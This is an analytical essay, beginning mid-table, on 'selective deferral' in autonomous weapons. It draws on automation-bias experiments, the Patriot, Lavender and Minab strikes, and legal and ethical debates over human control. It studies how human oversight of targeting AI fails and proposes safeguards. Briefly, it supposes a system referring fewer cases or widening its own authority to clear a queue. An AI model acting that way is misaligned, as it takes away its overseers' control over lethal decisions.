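| Checks each track | 8 | 4 | 6 |

An operator who rejects suggestions at random might turn down 10, and one who checks them might turn down 12, so the number of refusals is weak evidence of whether an operator is judging. An investigator has to know which suggestions were wrong. That is hard to find out in a war, but in an experiment researchers can give people bad advice on purpose.

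### What people do with bad advice

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. Participants practised on five aircraft and then had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten more. After most answers, an algorithm or a human analyst gave them advice that was randomly right or wrong, and they could change their answer.

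Participants switched their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Those with the least knowledge and experience of AI had about a 20% chance of switching when an algorithm advised them. The chance rose to 25% among people who knew somewhat more, and fell to 16% among those who knew the most. A little knowledge may therefore make people trust a machine too much, though the differences are modest and switching was sometimes correct.

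Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the original experiment. In the easier rounds, people could check the aircraft's wings and tail against a guide. The cadets followed an algorithm's wrong advice in 3.9% of all these rounds and the civilians in 9.0%. Among the rounds with wrong advice, after adjustment for skill at the task and other differences, the estimates are about 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians.

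The cadets also paid more attention to how good the advice was likely to be. They switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had undergone extensive testing as when testing was still under way, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Military training may explain this, but the comparison can't prove it, because West Point selects its students and the civilians had answered three years earlier.

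By the paper's count, both groups also rejected correct advice in about 45% of the rounds. This probably overstates their distrust. The number of rounds analysed is close to the total number of easier rounds with an algorithm, so the count seems to include many rounds in which people kept a correct answer that the advice had only confirmed.

People deferred to a robot much more often in a simulation of drone warfare by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants saw eight images in quick succession, each shown for about two-thirds of a second with a symbol marking enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the images again without its symbol and had to say whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed at random. Participants answered again, and then decided whether to fire a missile.

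| | In the laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes, and the researchers had reminded them that errors could kill children. The stakes had some effect, since people were somewhat less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, but most still deferred to the robot.

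The task does not resemble real military procedure, as Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge. It also gave people nothing to check, because the symbol was gone when the image reappeared. Someone who is unsure and can't check has some reason to follow a partner who seems competent. In the easier aircraft rounds, people could look at the wings and tail. The experiments differ in other ways too, but together they suggest that the gravity of a decision does not make people judge for themselves if they have no evidence of their own.

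Expertise seems to reduce automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) collected nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. All four had tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. Those of the nine that also tested experts this way found much weaker bias. Many of the others used paid online participants, who had little reason to check anything.

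In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in the military, several participants said they did not trust a computer's morals, and none reported following the robot blindly. This is mildly reassuring, but people don't always know how much advice has influenced them, so their reports are weaker evidence than whether they changed their answers.

### When adding a person makes the result worse

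An operator who catches most of the machine's mistakes can still do harm by rejecting correct suggestions. If the careful operator at the port rejected 12 of the 90 correct suggestions instead of 4, there would be 14 errors, more than if nobody had checked.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. For tasks that involved choosing among fixed options, as a targeting decision does, the loss was 0.27.

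Whether a person and an AI together do better than the AI alone depends a lot on which of them is better at the task to begin with. In one experiment, people spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time and the AI 73%. Together they scored 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. In a bird identification task where the AI was also 73% accurate, people alone scored 81% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the machine.

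These averages don't apply directly to selective deferral, because in more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. A selective system keeps the cases it handles well and, if its flag works, sends people the cases they handle better. The operator would then be more like the people identifying birds than the people reading hotel reviews.

Newer evidence gives this some support. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to review 420 papers on generative AI and found the same pattern. People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of people or AI alone, by 0.35. Results were better when people and AI divided the work. But the researchers call that part of the analysis exploratory, and giving each side its own subtask is different from giving a person the doubtful cases.

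### Alarms that are usually false

At the port, 84% of the day's 590 referrals would be false alarms. Operators who learn this from experience may stop taking referrals seriously.

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, found that most people responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true, so if a quarter were true, they responded to about a quarter. An operator at the port who did the same, and chose which referrals to examine at random, would properly examine only about 15 of the day's 95 critical referrals. A real operator would probably choose better but could still miss many.

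False alarms don't always have this effect. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens and colleagues, 2009) examined 495 collision alerts, 45% of them false. It found that controllers at centres with more false alerts ignored more alerts, but found no evidence that they ignored true ones or responded more slowly. The controllers were already watching the aircraft and had often acted before the alert. The port's operator, by contrast, would usually be seeing a track for the first time.

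Highly reliable advice creates a different problem. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Both problems could occur together at the port, where an operator would have reason to approve quickly because most referrals would turn out not to need a person and most of the system's suggested labels would be right.

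### Training, explanations and hidden advice

The cadets are the best evidence here that training helps, though they were not a random group. But in the 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference on average.

One reason may be that many explanations don't make mistakes easier to spot. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarizes research in which explanations reduced overreliance only if they made checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. In the case of the families fleeing in fast boats, the explanation "speed and heading match earlier attacks" would only repeat the reason for the system's mistake. A recent camera image would give the operator something to check.

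People may also need to learn when an explanation is misleading. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed the studies behind the 2024 results. When people got explanations but no feedback on the right answers, they and the AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When they got both, the combination did about 0.3 standard deviations better, although the uncertainty range includes no gain. None of the experiments had varied the feedback to test its effect. A port could provide feedback in exercises, where the organizers know what each object is, even if it rarely could in operations.

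Holbrook and colleagues suggest withholding the machine's advice until people have thought for a set period or ask to see it. Such measures reduced overtrust in an experiment on planning healthy meals, but Holbrook and colleagues did not test them on decisions to kill. Their own results are a reason for caution, because most participants gave way when the robot disagreed, even though they had already given an answer and rated their confidence before it spoke.

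The port could therefore go further and never show the operator the system's label. If the operator and the system disagreed, the software could hold fire and ask for new evidence, such as a radio call, or for a second person's opinion. This would protect the operator's judgment, but it would take time and sometimes delay a correct shot, so it makes more sense for boats than for fast drones.

### The Patriot shootdowns

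During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, US Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of human and machine failures that began when an automated aid made an error, in an organization that tended to rely on the automatic settings.

The 2004 British accident report on the Tornado found that the Patriot's software classed the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery received no valid signal identifying the aircraft as friendly. The crew lacked a full picture of the air traffic around them because their own communications equipment had not arrived. The army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system.

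A rule that referred tracks to a person only when the software was uncertain would probably not have flagged the Tornado, because its track met the software's criteria for a missile. A cruder rule might have helped, such as one that referred every track near a return route for friendly aircraft.

The crew already had to decide whether to fire, so referring the decision to them would not have added human involvement. They could have discovered the error only with information from outside the battery or by waiting. According to the accident report, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew had little chance of judging independently, because nearly everything they knew about the target came from the machine that had misclassified it.

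The F/A-18 is a simpler case. Nobody judged that target, because the order to make the launchers ready started the engagement automatically.

People can also override a machine that is right, so more human control does not always prevent deaths. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

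### Lavender

The Israeli military used a system called Lavender in Gaza to process data about suspected militants. How people used its output is disputed. Anonymous sources reported approvals that took 20 seconds.

The army told the Guardian in April 2024 that it did not use AI to identify terrorist operatives. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said the army's rules required analysts to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues cite later Washington Post reporting and conclude that the claim that operators had only seconds to decide was probably wrong. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept.

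Whichever account is right, flagging uncertain cases for human review would have had limited value. The reports allege that the software gave each person a score and that commanders set a cut-off. If so, a deferring system would have referred people with scores near the cut-off to a human, but not a civilian whose score was mistakenly far above it.

Whether a person judged a target or only approved it depends on whether they could have recognized a mistake by the software. An officer who checked only that the target was male would have rejected a woman the software had listed, but not a man it had confused with someone else. Analysts who consulted separate sources, as the army says its rules require, could have caught that mistake. To find out whether they did, an investigator would need records of how analysts handled the wrong recommendations, not just the total number they rejected.

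### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission reported that 157 people died and that there were grounds to believe the US strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Intercept (2026) reported that President Trump at first blamed Iran. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

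Satellite images show that the building did not look like part of a base. The New York Times (2026) found that a fence put up between 2013 and 2016 separated it from the neighbouring military base. The nearby watchtowers were gone, and the building had public entrances, a painted sports field, and blue and pink walls. A play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017, according to an analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

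The explanation of how the building became a target comes mostly from unnamed officials. People briefed on the preliminary findings told the Times that the Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps develop targets, still labelled the building as military when it passed the data to Central Command, the headquarters running the war.

#### What Maven did

Maven is the Pentagon's main targeting software, built by the US company Palantir. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes it as condensing hours or days of planning into minutes. Before the war, according to Kahn and colleagues, 20 people using it had matched the performance of a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Such a team can plan many more strikes per person, which leaves each person less time to check each building.

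Accounts of Maven's part in this strike differ. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site. Erfan (2026), summarizing Bloomberg's report in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, writes that officials involved in the unreleased review also blamed old imagery, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. Semafor's sources blame people rather than AI.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026). David Petraeus, a retired US general, also believes a human made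 the final decision.

These statements are compatible. Software that relies on an outdated entry can recommend a school as a target, and a person can then approve it without looking at a recent image. Even if a human made the final decision, they may have only approved the recommendation without judging it themselves.

#### The warning that people reportedly bypassed

Minab is unusual because a flag may have fired. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays what three sources told CNN: the Pentagon's target-development platform had built-in alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and officials ignored repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency". If their account is accurate, a crude rule about the age of the data flagged a problem that a measure of the software's confidence would probably have missed.

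Someone who followed up such a warning could have learned that the target was a school, because both satellite images and public information showed it. In the invented case of the launcher beside the hidden shelter, neither source showed the shelter. But Semafor points out that reviewers of the school target who had only the outdated information, and did not compare old and new images, would have had little reason to doubt it. The warning was useful only if it led someone to look at new evidence.

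The sources say staff ignored the warning out of haste, but false alarms may be another explanation. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting, told The Intercept that reliance on outdated imagery was common. If so, warnings about old data may have been common too, and most probably concerned buildings that had not become schools. Staff could have learned to dismiss the warnings, although no public evidence shows how often they appeared.

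There were also fewer people whose job was to look for civilians. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that in 2025 the Trump administration ended a programme that called for mapping civilians' locations in real time before an attack.

Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. Software that compares old and new images could well catch a case like this one, but it would need recent images, because a second program that read the same outdated database would repeat the mistake. If the software flags a target, a rule that blocks the strike until someone has examined a recent image is a stronger safeguard than an alert that a busy officer can dismiss.

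### What the operator never sees

Selective deferral would give the port's operator far fewer decisions and more time for each. The operator would also know that something about a referred track needs attention, which is a reason not to accept the system's label. With a camera, a radio and some practice, the operator could make a real judgment about a doubtful boat.

For the other tracks, nobody gives an answer, so the operator's knowledge cannot correct the system. Researchers call a failure to act because a machine gave no warning an error of omission. Kahn and colleagues note that their experiment could not measure such errors, because people could change an answer only after receiving advice. Holbrook and colleagues also gave people advice in every trial. The cadets' good results therefore provide little evidence about whether an operator would notice a missed flag.

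To look for missed flags, the port could add 50 randomly chosen unflagged tracks a day to the operator's queue, with the system's label hidden. But because only 5 of the more than 9,400 unflagged tracks each day are missed flags, the sample would include one about every 38 days. In that time, the system would have handled nearly 190 other critical tracks without referring them to the operator.

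## Does selective deferral meet a requirement of human control?

An operator who never sees a track has no direct say in what happens to it. Anyone who thinks the port's system is under human control therefore has to find most of that control in what people did before they switched it on. The case rests on four premises:

1. The law requires lawful attacks, but doesn't require a person in each decision.
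2. Limits that people set in advance, together with referrals, let a commander foresee and bound what the weapon does.
3. The system makes the decisions it keeps at least as well as people would.
4. Responsibility leads back to the people who set the limits and the threshold for referral.

### What the law requires of a person

In their Lieber Institute post, Jensen and Sharp set out the view that the law of armed conflict requires competent and reasonable analysis but does not require a human to do it. US delegates in Geneva, however, say that the law already requires human judgment about distinction, proportionality and precautions, but that the right amount varies with the weapon and the mission, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). In March 2026 the delegates rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

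The ICRC replies that legal assessments belong to people, because the law addresses some duties expressly to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". A person must also judge whether the machine's methods are good enough for the particular attack. The ICRC also treats each engagement by an autonomous weapon as a separate attack that begins when someone activates the weapon, so in its view a commander who switches on the port's system at dusk begins every attack it makes that night.

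So even the ICRC does not insist on a person at the moment of each shot, provided that someone has judged every possible shot beforehand. The remaining dispute is whether a flag can replace some of that judgment. The ICRC's position implies that it can't, because a flag is a technical feature that follows instructions issued in advance. The ICRC holds that neither advance instructions nor technical features, such as a self-deactivation mechanism, are sufficient precautions by themselves.

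The duty to take feasible precautions is harder to satisfy. The ICRC argues that using an autonomous weapon does not excuse an attacker from taking precautions that would have been feasible with another weapon. If the port's operator could have radioed a boat before the system sank it, the commander can hardly defend the failure to do so by saying that the system did not flag the boat.

An operator's ability to check every target depends on how many objects the system would fire on, not on the 10,000 tracks a day that a defender of selective deferral would cite. An operator can check five boats a day, but nobody can check 60 drones in ten minutes. The first premise is therefore sound for fast, uncrewed targets and weak for boats.

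### Control through limits

Nathan Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, argues that a weapon can be under meaningful human control even when nobody is watching it. He borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", in which people write the rules, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. He holds that the control that matters is in the policy loop.

Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that recognizes tanks by radar, engine noise and ground vibration. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. A user who knows this can keep it away from building sites and farmland, or send it out at night, when farmers are at home and enemy tanks are still deployed. They can also add a camera and require all the sensors to agree, load a list of markings the weapon must never attack, or fit a warhead too small to bring down a building. Each step rules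 out some bad outcomes. If the weapon still hits a bulldozer, Wood says its user controlled it, much as a soldier controls a grenade thrown into a building where a civilian might be hiding.

This is a good argument that prior control is real control, but Wood sometimes sets the bar for control too low. He writes that someone who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control of the gun and is using it negligently. The ICRC draws the opposite conclusion from the same image. It says that activating a weapon whose effects the user can't predict is "tantamount to blind firing" and shows a lack of control. Both condemn the shooter. But if blind firing counts as control, telling a negotiator that a weapon is under control conveys very little.

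Wood also gives a stricter and more useful standard, under which users must know the weapon well enough to reasonably foresee what it will do. The ICRC would add details, such as how the sensors perform at night and how the weapon responds to false signals from an enemy, but its position here is close to Wood's.

The port's commander can meet that standard for the limits because, barring a malfunction, the system will not fire outside the zone or after the permitted hours. The standard is harder to meet for the flag. The commander may learn from tests that the flag misses about 5 critical tracks in 100, but not which ones it will miss, and the rate may change with the weather or the enemy's tactics.

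A commander may be relying for control on the system's limits or on the flag that refers decisions to a human. One test is whether the commander would still switch the system on if the flag were broken and the machine made every decision itself. If so, the limits provide the control and the referrals are an extra safeguard. Otherwise, control depends on the flag, and the commander can't foresee what will happen to families fleeing in fast boats.

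Wood's paper distinguishes machines that extend a person's will from machines onto which people offload it. Software that recommends targets is often the second kind, because of automation bias, and a referral that arrives with a suggested label also recommends a target. Oddly, this implies that the port's commander might have better control over the tracks no person reviews than the operator has over the referred ones. That conclusion fits a hurried operator but not one with a camera, a radio and time to use them, and Wood accepts that design and training make a difference.

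He also assumes that states act in good faith, excludes weapons that keep learning in the field, and says that his argument is not necessarily a case for using autonomous weapons.

### Moving judgment upstream

Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues in an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute that the moment of firing is the worst place to put human judgment.

Suppose intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, and soldiers see one. They look at how it moves, when it appeared and how close it is to known threats. Santoro argues that if these cues are systematic enough to guide a soldier, engineers can put them into a model. If they are hunches formed under stress, they are a poor basis for a decision to kill. And if the situation is too new for the model, there is little reason to expect one overloaded operator to do better.

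Santoro also wants leaders to settle the trade-off between missed threats and dead civilians beforehand, in doctrine and law, so that it does not depend on who is on shift. Setting the port's penalties at 1,000 and 50 is a decision of this kind.

*Operationalising human control*, published by Grounded Curiosity, argues instead that human input at earlier stages can't substitute for control by the user during a specific attack, because the law calls for judgments about the particular context. The example of the launcher beside the hidden shelter illustrates this, because no design choice made months earlier can supply a fact that is missing from the data.

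Santoro's argument allows for this, since it concerns operators who have very little time and no more information than the system. It works well for such operators but is much weaker when a person can get more information by calling the boat.

It also supports selective deferral less than it first seems to. Santoro would keep operators, but as monitors who watch for signs that the system as a whole is going wrong. At the port, a monitor might notice that the system had just fired on three fishing boats of the same type. An operator working through a queue of referrals could easily miss the pattern. To follow Santoro's advice, the port would need someone who watched the system and answered no referrals.

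### Accuracy and legality

*The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2025) gives the most careful defence of the third premise. Heller, a professor of international law in Copenhagen, would permit an autonomous weapon only in combat situations where it can comply with the law at least as well as human soldiers, and would require the state that wants to use it to prove this. He thinks weapons may pass this test fairly soon in the air and at sea, but that they could take decades to pass it for close fighting in dense cities, or may never do so.

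Critics object that accuracy alone does not make a weapon lawful, because the law requires more than recognizing objects. Heller answers that much of the law depends on what a soldier can see. A combatant in uniform is a lawful target even if he has no intention of fighting, and surrender begins when he raises his hands or waves a white flag. The rules have to be simple enough for frightened people to follow. Heller admits exceptions, such as two boys playing with toy guns.

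The ICRC's examples suggest that there are many exceptions when the target is a person. States disagree even about the white flag. France and Belgium are among those that take it as surrender, while the United States and Canada take it as a request to talk. A soldier putting down a rifle may look to a sensor like one about to raise it. Two civilians stealing weapons from a base may look identical, but one who means to sell them is still protected from attack, while one who means to help the enemy is not.

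Heller's argument is stronger for objects that are military by nature, such as warships, than for fishing boats, whose use can change from day to day.

Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, add that the comparison should use autonomous weapons as they are, with poor data and brittle software, rather than an imagined, perfectly rational system. Heller can accept this, because his test is empirical and puts the burden on the state. But the military would then need results from the tracks the system handles itself instead of deferring to a human, and such results are rarely public.

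Even good results might not be enough. Suppose that, among the tracks it does not defer to humans, the system wrongly sinks six civilian boats in a year, where human operators would have sunk ten. The system does better by Heller's standard. But if all six are the same local type of boat, sunk on different evenings, a commander who knew about the first and changed nothing could not justify the later sinkings by citing the lower total. The law requires an attacker to do everything feasible to stop an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective.

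Comparing the machine with people working alone also leaves out how well the two would do together. If an operator's check on every boat would have cut the six mistakes to two, and there was time for it, the duty to take feasible precautions may require that check, even if the machine alone does better than an unaided human.

Heller's rule for teams is that people should be in the loop when we can't trust the weapon and out of it when we can. Selective deferral applies this rule case by case, but the weapon itself must determine when it can be trusted.

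### Who answers for a missed flag

In *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms. It does so for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A pilot who did this would have committed a war crime, but here it is hard to say who should be put on trial.

Sparrow argues that it is unethical to use weapons that learn and choose their own targets, because no one can fairly be held responsible for the deaths they cause. A just war requires that someone answer for each death, since otherwise we treat our enemies like vermin. The programmers may have warned the buyer that the machine could choose wrong targets, and a machine that learns can do things they had no way to predict. The commander sent it into battle but did not control its choice, so blaming the commander would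 be unfair. Punishing the machine is pointless unless it can suffer. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who can act for themselves but are too young to blame and are never fully under the control of the adults who send them. Others call this problem the responsibility gap.

Several writers deny that there is a responsibility gap. Wood (2024), in *Reply to Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence*, says that in almost all cases some person is obviously responsible for the decision to deploy the weapon and for what follows. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, divides responsibility along the chain of command. The IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* points to existing legal doctrines about people who direct others to do wrong. Santoro adds that armed forces already distinguish mistakes, negligence and deliberate wrongdoing,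 and could apply the same distinctions to engineers and procurement officers.

These replies work in the port case. Sparrow accepts that existing autonomous weapons are like long-range artillery, whose commander is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place. The responsibility gap he describes appears as machines come to act on their own goals. The port's system applies a target profile and penalties that people chose, so it is much closer to artillery.

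Selective deferral still leaves a more ordinary gap in responsibility. The system might fail to flag a track for the operator and sink a family's boat. An engineer chose the penalties, testers reported the miss rate, a commander accepted both, and the operator never saw the track. All of them may have done their jobs properly. SIPRI (2022), a peace research institute in Stockholm, observes that nobody disputes that humans must stay responsible, but that the policy debate has paid little attention to how to hold them responsible in practice.

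One remedy is for a named commander to sign for the number of flags the system is expected to miss, as well as for the zone and the hours. Sparrow thinks grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible for a death and the reasons for it. The commander could at least answer them by saying, "I accepted that the system would miss one critical track in twenty," although that would be terrible to hear.

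Blame could also distort the design, because a unit that worries about it would have a reason to want fewer referrals. Jensen and Sharp want people who step in without good reason and make things worse to bear responsibility for it. That is fair, but it means an operator takes a personal risk with every referral, while nobody at the console takes any risk over the tracks the system handles itself.

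### Does each death need a human decision?

Some critics would reject selective deferral even if all four premises were true. In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer argue that only humans should make life-and-death decisions on the battlefield. This objection is a matter of principle, so better technology would not remove it.

The usual argument for requiring human control appeals to human dignity. The ICRC blog post *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018) discusses a version by Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn that draws on Kant's idea that nobody may treat a person as a mere object. Machines sometimes kill people by accident, but in Johnson and Axinn's view, programming one to kill a human being abandons the idea of dignity. Schwarz and Renic emphasize that a soldier, unlike a machine, knows what it means to kill. Programming a weapon whose targets nobody knows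 in advance also differs from deciding to kill in the moment.

The principle is that nobody should die in an attack that no person decided on. The table applies it to some familiar weapons and to the port.

| Case | What a person decided to attack | Does it satisfy the principle? |
|---|---|---|
| Missile fired at a chosen ship | This ship, now | Yes |
| Artillery fired at a position the crew can't see | This place, now | Yes, though nobody decided on each person there |
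| Anti-vehicle mine | Any vehicle that crosses this spot, for weeks or longer | Only if laying the mine counts as the decision |
| Boat that the port's system refers | This boat, now | Yes, if the operator really judges |
| Boat that the port's system sinks without asking | Anything that fits the profile in this zone tonight | Only if switching the system on counts as the decision |

The principle can accommodate artillery, which is often offered as a counterexample. Heller's version of the objection is "reconnaissance by fire", in which soldiers shoot into an area without knowing who is there. Schwarz and Renic reply that a person who understands killing still decided to shoot and can answer for it.

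Mines are a harder test of the principle. If laying a mine counts as a human decision about the attack, so does switching on the port's system. If it doesn't, anti-vehicle mines violate the principle, and many states still keep them. Sparrow accepts something like the second answer for anti-personnel mines, which he thinks are wrong partly because nobody takes responsibility for who dies. Treaties also restrict some mines, though they don't adopt the principle. Rules agreed in 1907 required some sea mines to become harmless once their users lost control of them. In 1997 most states banned mines that a person sets off, but no such ban covers mines meant for vehicles.

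The CAPTOR, a sea mine that launches a torpedo at submarines, is also a problem for Heller's critics. Schwarz and Renic reply that newer weapons would use much broader criteria and act with far more autonomy. They are right, but this is a difference of degree. It supports requiring better prior control, through tight limits on what a weapon may attack.

Some also doubt that autonomous weapons inherently violate human dignity. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* points out that opponents have struggled to name a property that all autonomous weapons and no other weapons have, and that always violates dignity. *Human dignity and autonomous robotics* suggests that a precise weapon that kills instantly might even be better than what soldiers suffer now.

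The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) argues that if a drone can fly either by itself or under remote control, an outsider who sees it kill someone can't tell whether it violated that person's dignity. Selective deferral raises much the same problem. At the port, the wreck of a boat that an operator judged would look the same as the wreck of one that nobody saw. This is awkward for the dignity objection but hardly defeats it, since whether a killing was murder or an accident can also depend on something invisible at the scene. It is a good reason to record which decisions a person made.

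The principle leaves room for selective deferral because it applies only to killing people. A system that handled drones by itself and referred to a human anything that could have a person aboard would come close to satisfying it, though people could still be killed by falling wreckage or aboard a vessel wrongly believed to be empty. The system would defer under a fixed rule about the type of object, regardless of its confidence.

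### Two systems, the same harm

Suppose two ports each have a system that proposes 1,000 engagements a year, and each port wrongly hits ten civilian boats in that time. At the first port, an operator approves every engagement. Schwarz and Renic describe targeting work in which people authorize up to 80 targets an hour, and at that rate the operator has 45 seconds for each. At the second port, the system refers one case in twenty to an operator, who spends 15 minutes on it.

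| | Hurried approval of every case | Careful answers to one case in twenty |
|---|---|---|
| Cases a person sees | 1,000 | 50 |
| Time for each | 45 seconds | 15 minutes |
| Total time | 12.5 hours | 12.5 hours |
| Civilian boats the system proposes to hit | 10 | 15 |
| Mistakes the operator stops | 0 | 5 |
| Civilian boats hit | 10 | 10 |

The two operators spend the same number of hours on the job, with equally bad results. The first port would satisfy a rule requiring human approval for each attack, but the second would not. The ICRC's paper also treats the ports differently, because it covers weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention but not software that only advises. A treaty with the same scope would apply to the port with the careful operator but not to the one with the hurried operator.

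That seems backwards. If automatic approval replaced each operator, nothing would change at the first port, but 15 boats would be hit at the second. The operator makes a difference only at the second port, so that port is under more human control.

But this depends on which cases the system flags. If the five mistakes that the operator caught had been among the 950 cases nobody saw, the operator's care would not have prevented them. For the ten boats that the second port hit, the only human control was whatever the commander had done in advance.

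The first port is also easier to repair. A person already sees every mistaken target there, so more staff and a slower pace might help catch some of them. Spending fifteen minutes on each of the 1,000 cases would take 250 hours a year, which is not much for a port in wartime if the cases are slow boats spread over many days. At the second port, giving the operator more time would not help with the cases the system doesn't defer. Careful human approval of every engagement is better than either system when there is time for it, so there is a good case for selective deferral only when there isn't enough time to check them all.

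The operator's care should not depend on character alone. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) suggests "mindful" control as a standard, with interfaces that make people think before they approve. For example, the software could block approval until the operator has checked through other sources that no civilians are near the target.

### Terms that both sides could accept

People who disagree about principles may still be able to agree on conditions. Perišić (2025) notes that opponents of a total ban don't necessarily believe that autonomous weapons respect human dignity, and that some just prefer other solutions. Four conditions would answer much of the criticism.

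People must set the criteria and threshold for referring a track to a human. A named commander should approve both, know roughly what they miss, and decide on any change. The system must not start referring fewer tracks because it is busy or because operators have been agreeing with it. These rules make it much clearer who is accountable when the system fails to refer a track it should have.

If no human answers the system's query, it must hold fire wherever civilians may be present. This default may lead a system that weighs expected consequences to ask less often, so the commander should also forbid it to engage without an answer when the chance that a track is civilian exceeds a set limit, or when the object could carry a crew.

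The number of referrals must stay within what the operators can handle. If each of the port's 590 daily referrals took five minutes, they would take about 49 hours a day. Three operators on duty at all times would be busy about two-thirds of the time, which leaves enough slack for uneven arrivals but not for a raid. When the queue overflows, the commander can shrink the zone, drop boats from the target profile or call in more staff. The software should not clear the queue by expanding its own authority.

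Finally, people must sample and review the decisions that the system did not refer to them. Shots deserve more attention than decisions not to fire, because they are few and irreversible. If the system fires 20 times a day without referral, reviewing every shot for 15 minutes takes five hours. Reviewers can check a random sample of the other decisions. If they find that a target was civilian, the system should stop engaging that type of object until someone has explained the mistake.

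Heller, Wood and Santoro could probably accept these conditions, which make their premises easier to test but would let some drones through. The ICRC would also want targets that are military by nature, no civilians in the area, and a supervisor who can intervene and switch the weapon off. The port could meet these requirements for drones over closed waters, with referrals as an extra safeguard, but not for boats in a working harbour. Rosert and Sauer could accept selective deferral only if a person decided on every attack that might kill someone.

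These conditions don't answer every objection. They don't help when neither the system nor its data gives any sign that something is wrong, as with the hidden shelter. Review comes after the shot, so it can protect only the next boat. A government that shares the ICRC's view will still say that a commander who can't vouch for every possible strike may not activate the weapon, however good the sampling. And anyone who believes that each death needs a human decision will object if the system kills even one person without a referral.

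Sparrow's other warning also still applies. He expected insistence on human approval to work only in the short to medium term, because battles get faster, enemies attack communication links, and a force that waits for people is at a disadvantage against one that doesn't. Meeting each of the four conditions takes time or staff, or means missing some targets. A port that has kept to them in quiet periods will be under the most pressure to drop them during a large raid, when the system is making the most decisions by itself.
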